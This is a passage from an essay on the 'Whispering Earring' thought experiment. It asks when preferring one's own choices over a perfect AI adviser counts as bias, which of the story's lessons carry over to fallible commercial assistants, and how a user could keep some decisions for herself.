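Her preference is a bias only if it rests on an error, such as overrating her own judgement. If she knows exactly what she would gain from the earring and still wants to choose for herself where she lives, it is hard to say what she has got wrong.

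Some resistance to following an adviser that is always right is probably only attachment to what is familiar. If everyone had worn such an adviser as an earring since childhood, few would take it off to choose their own breakfast and be disappointed one day in three. More might take it off to find out whom they would befriend without help. People who already follow a navigation system's route without a sense of loss have little reason to mind similar advice about breakfast.

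The charge of bias is much stronger when the mistake would harm other people, as Enoch argued about moral advice. A reader of the essay on Substack asked whether people might demand that others wear such devices to protect everyone else from their bad decisions. The earring in the story would be poorly suited to this because it aims at the wearer's happiness. It would protect other people only to the extent that their troubles made the wearer unhappy.

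An adviser that counted everyone's interests equally would answer the demand better, and defenders of deference often have one in mind. They argue that people neglect distant strangers and future generations, have confused moral intuitions, and fail to cooperate on problems such as climate change. Some also say that nobody knows what the best future looks like. Cosmos Institute points out that, if so, they can't be confident that maximising expected value is the right rule to give the system either. This is a serious objection for a real adviser, but the story avoids it by stipulating that the earring is right.

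### What applies to real advisers

Some of the story's lessons depend on the stipulation that the adviser is always right, so they don't apply to existing AI. No current model is reliable enough to obey without checks, and the 2026 essay acknowledges that current models are "obviously not the Whispering Earring". The argument that the wearer survives doesn't apply either, because an assistant that stores two years of Dana's messages has a record of her but nothing like her mind.

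Dana also can't ask a commercial assistant how much to use it and treat the answer as final. The earring first advises its wearer to take it off, but a company that earns money from subscriptions or ads has a reason not to train its assistant to give similar advice.

Other conclusions don't depend on the adviser being perfect. A hint spoils a crossword whether it is right or wrong, and Dana's brother wants her own apology however well a chatbot writes. When two lives would be about equally good, a fallible adviser has even less basis for choosing between them than a perfect one. The example with 60, 70 and 80 points also applies to any adviser that currently gets better results than its user. Dana shouldn't judge the adviser's value only by how much worse she does without it, because the adviser may have caused part of a large gap.

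The limits work better with a real adviser than with the earring. If Dana can't see any rationale for a perfect adviser's recommendation, she learns only that it knows more than she does. If the adviser is fallible, her failure to see a rationale is also some evidence that it made a mistake, though this evidence weakens as the adviser improves. Time away from the adviser maintains skills she may need, because a real adviser can fail or become too expensive.

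The earring's role in the story grows steadily from major decisions to muscle movements, which is also a useful warning, because each extension looked sensible once the previous one had worked. *a market of whispering earrings* describes a real version, in which people put all their data in one place and gradually hand over work to a private AI, and raises the question of what they should remain in control of. That question is easier to answer before the handover begins. Dana could list the subjects she wants to keep for herself, such as her friendships and how she speaks to her parents, and remove one only after writing down a good reason while the assistant is off.

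Locking the adviser in a vault, as the sage recommended, has drawbacks that the story leaves out. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in which people who do without AI help may lose agency because complex decisions overwhelm them, while those who accept it may lose autonomy to whoever controls how the AI presents their choices. If Dana refuses all help with a pension she doesn't understand, the people who designed its default options will have made most of the decision for her.
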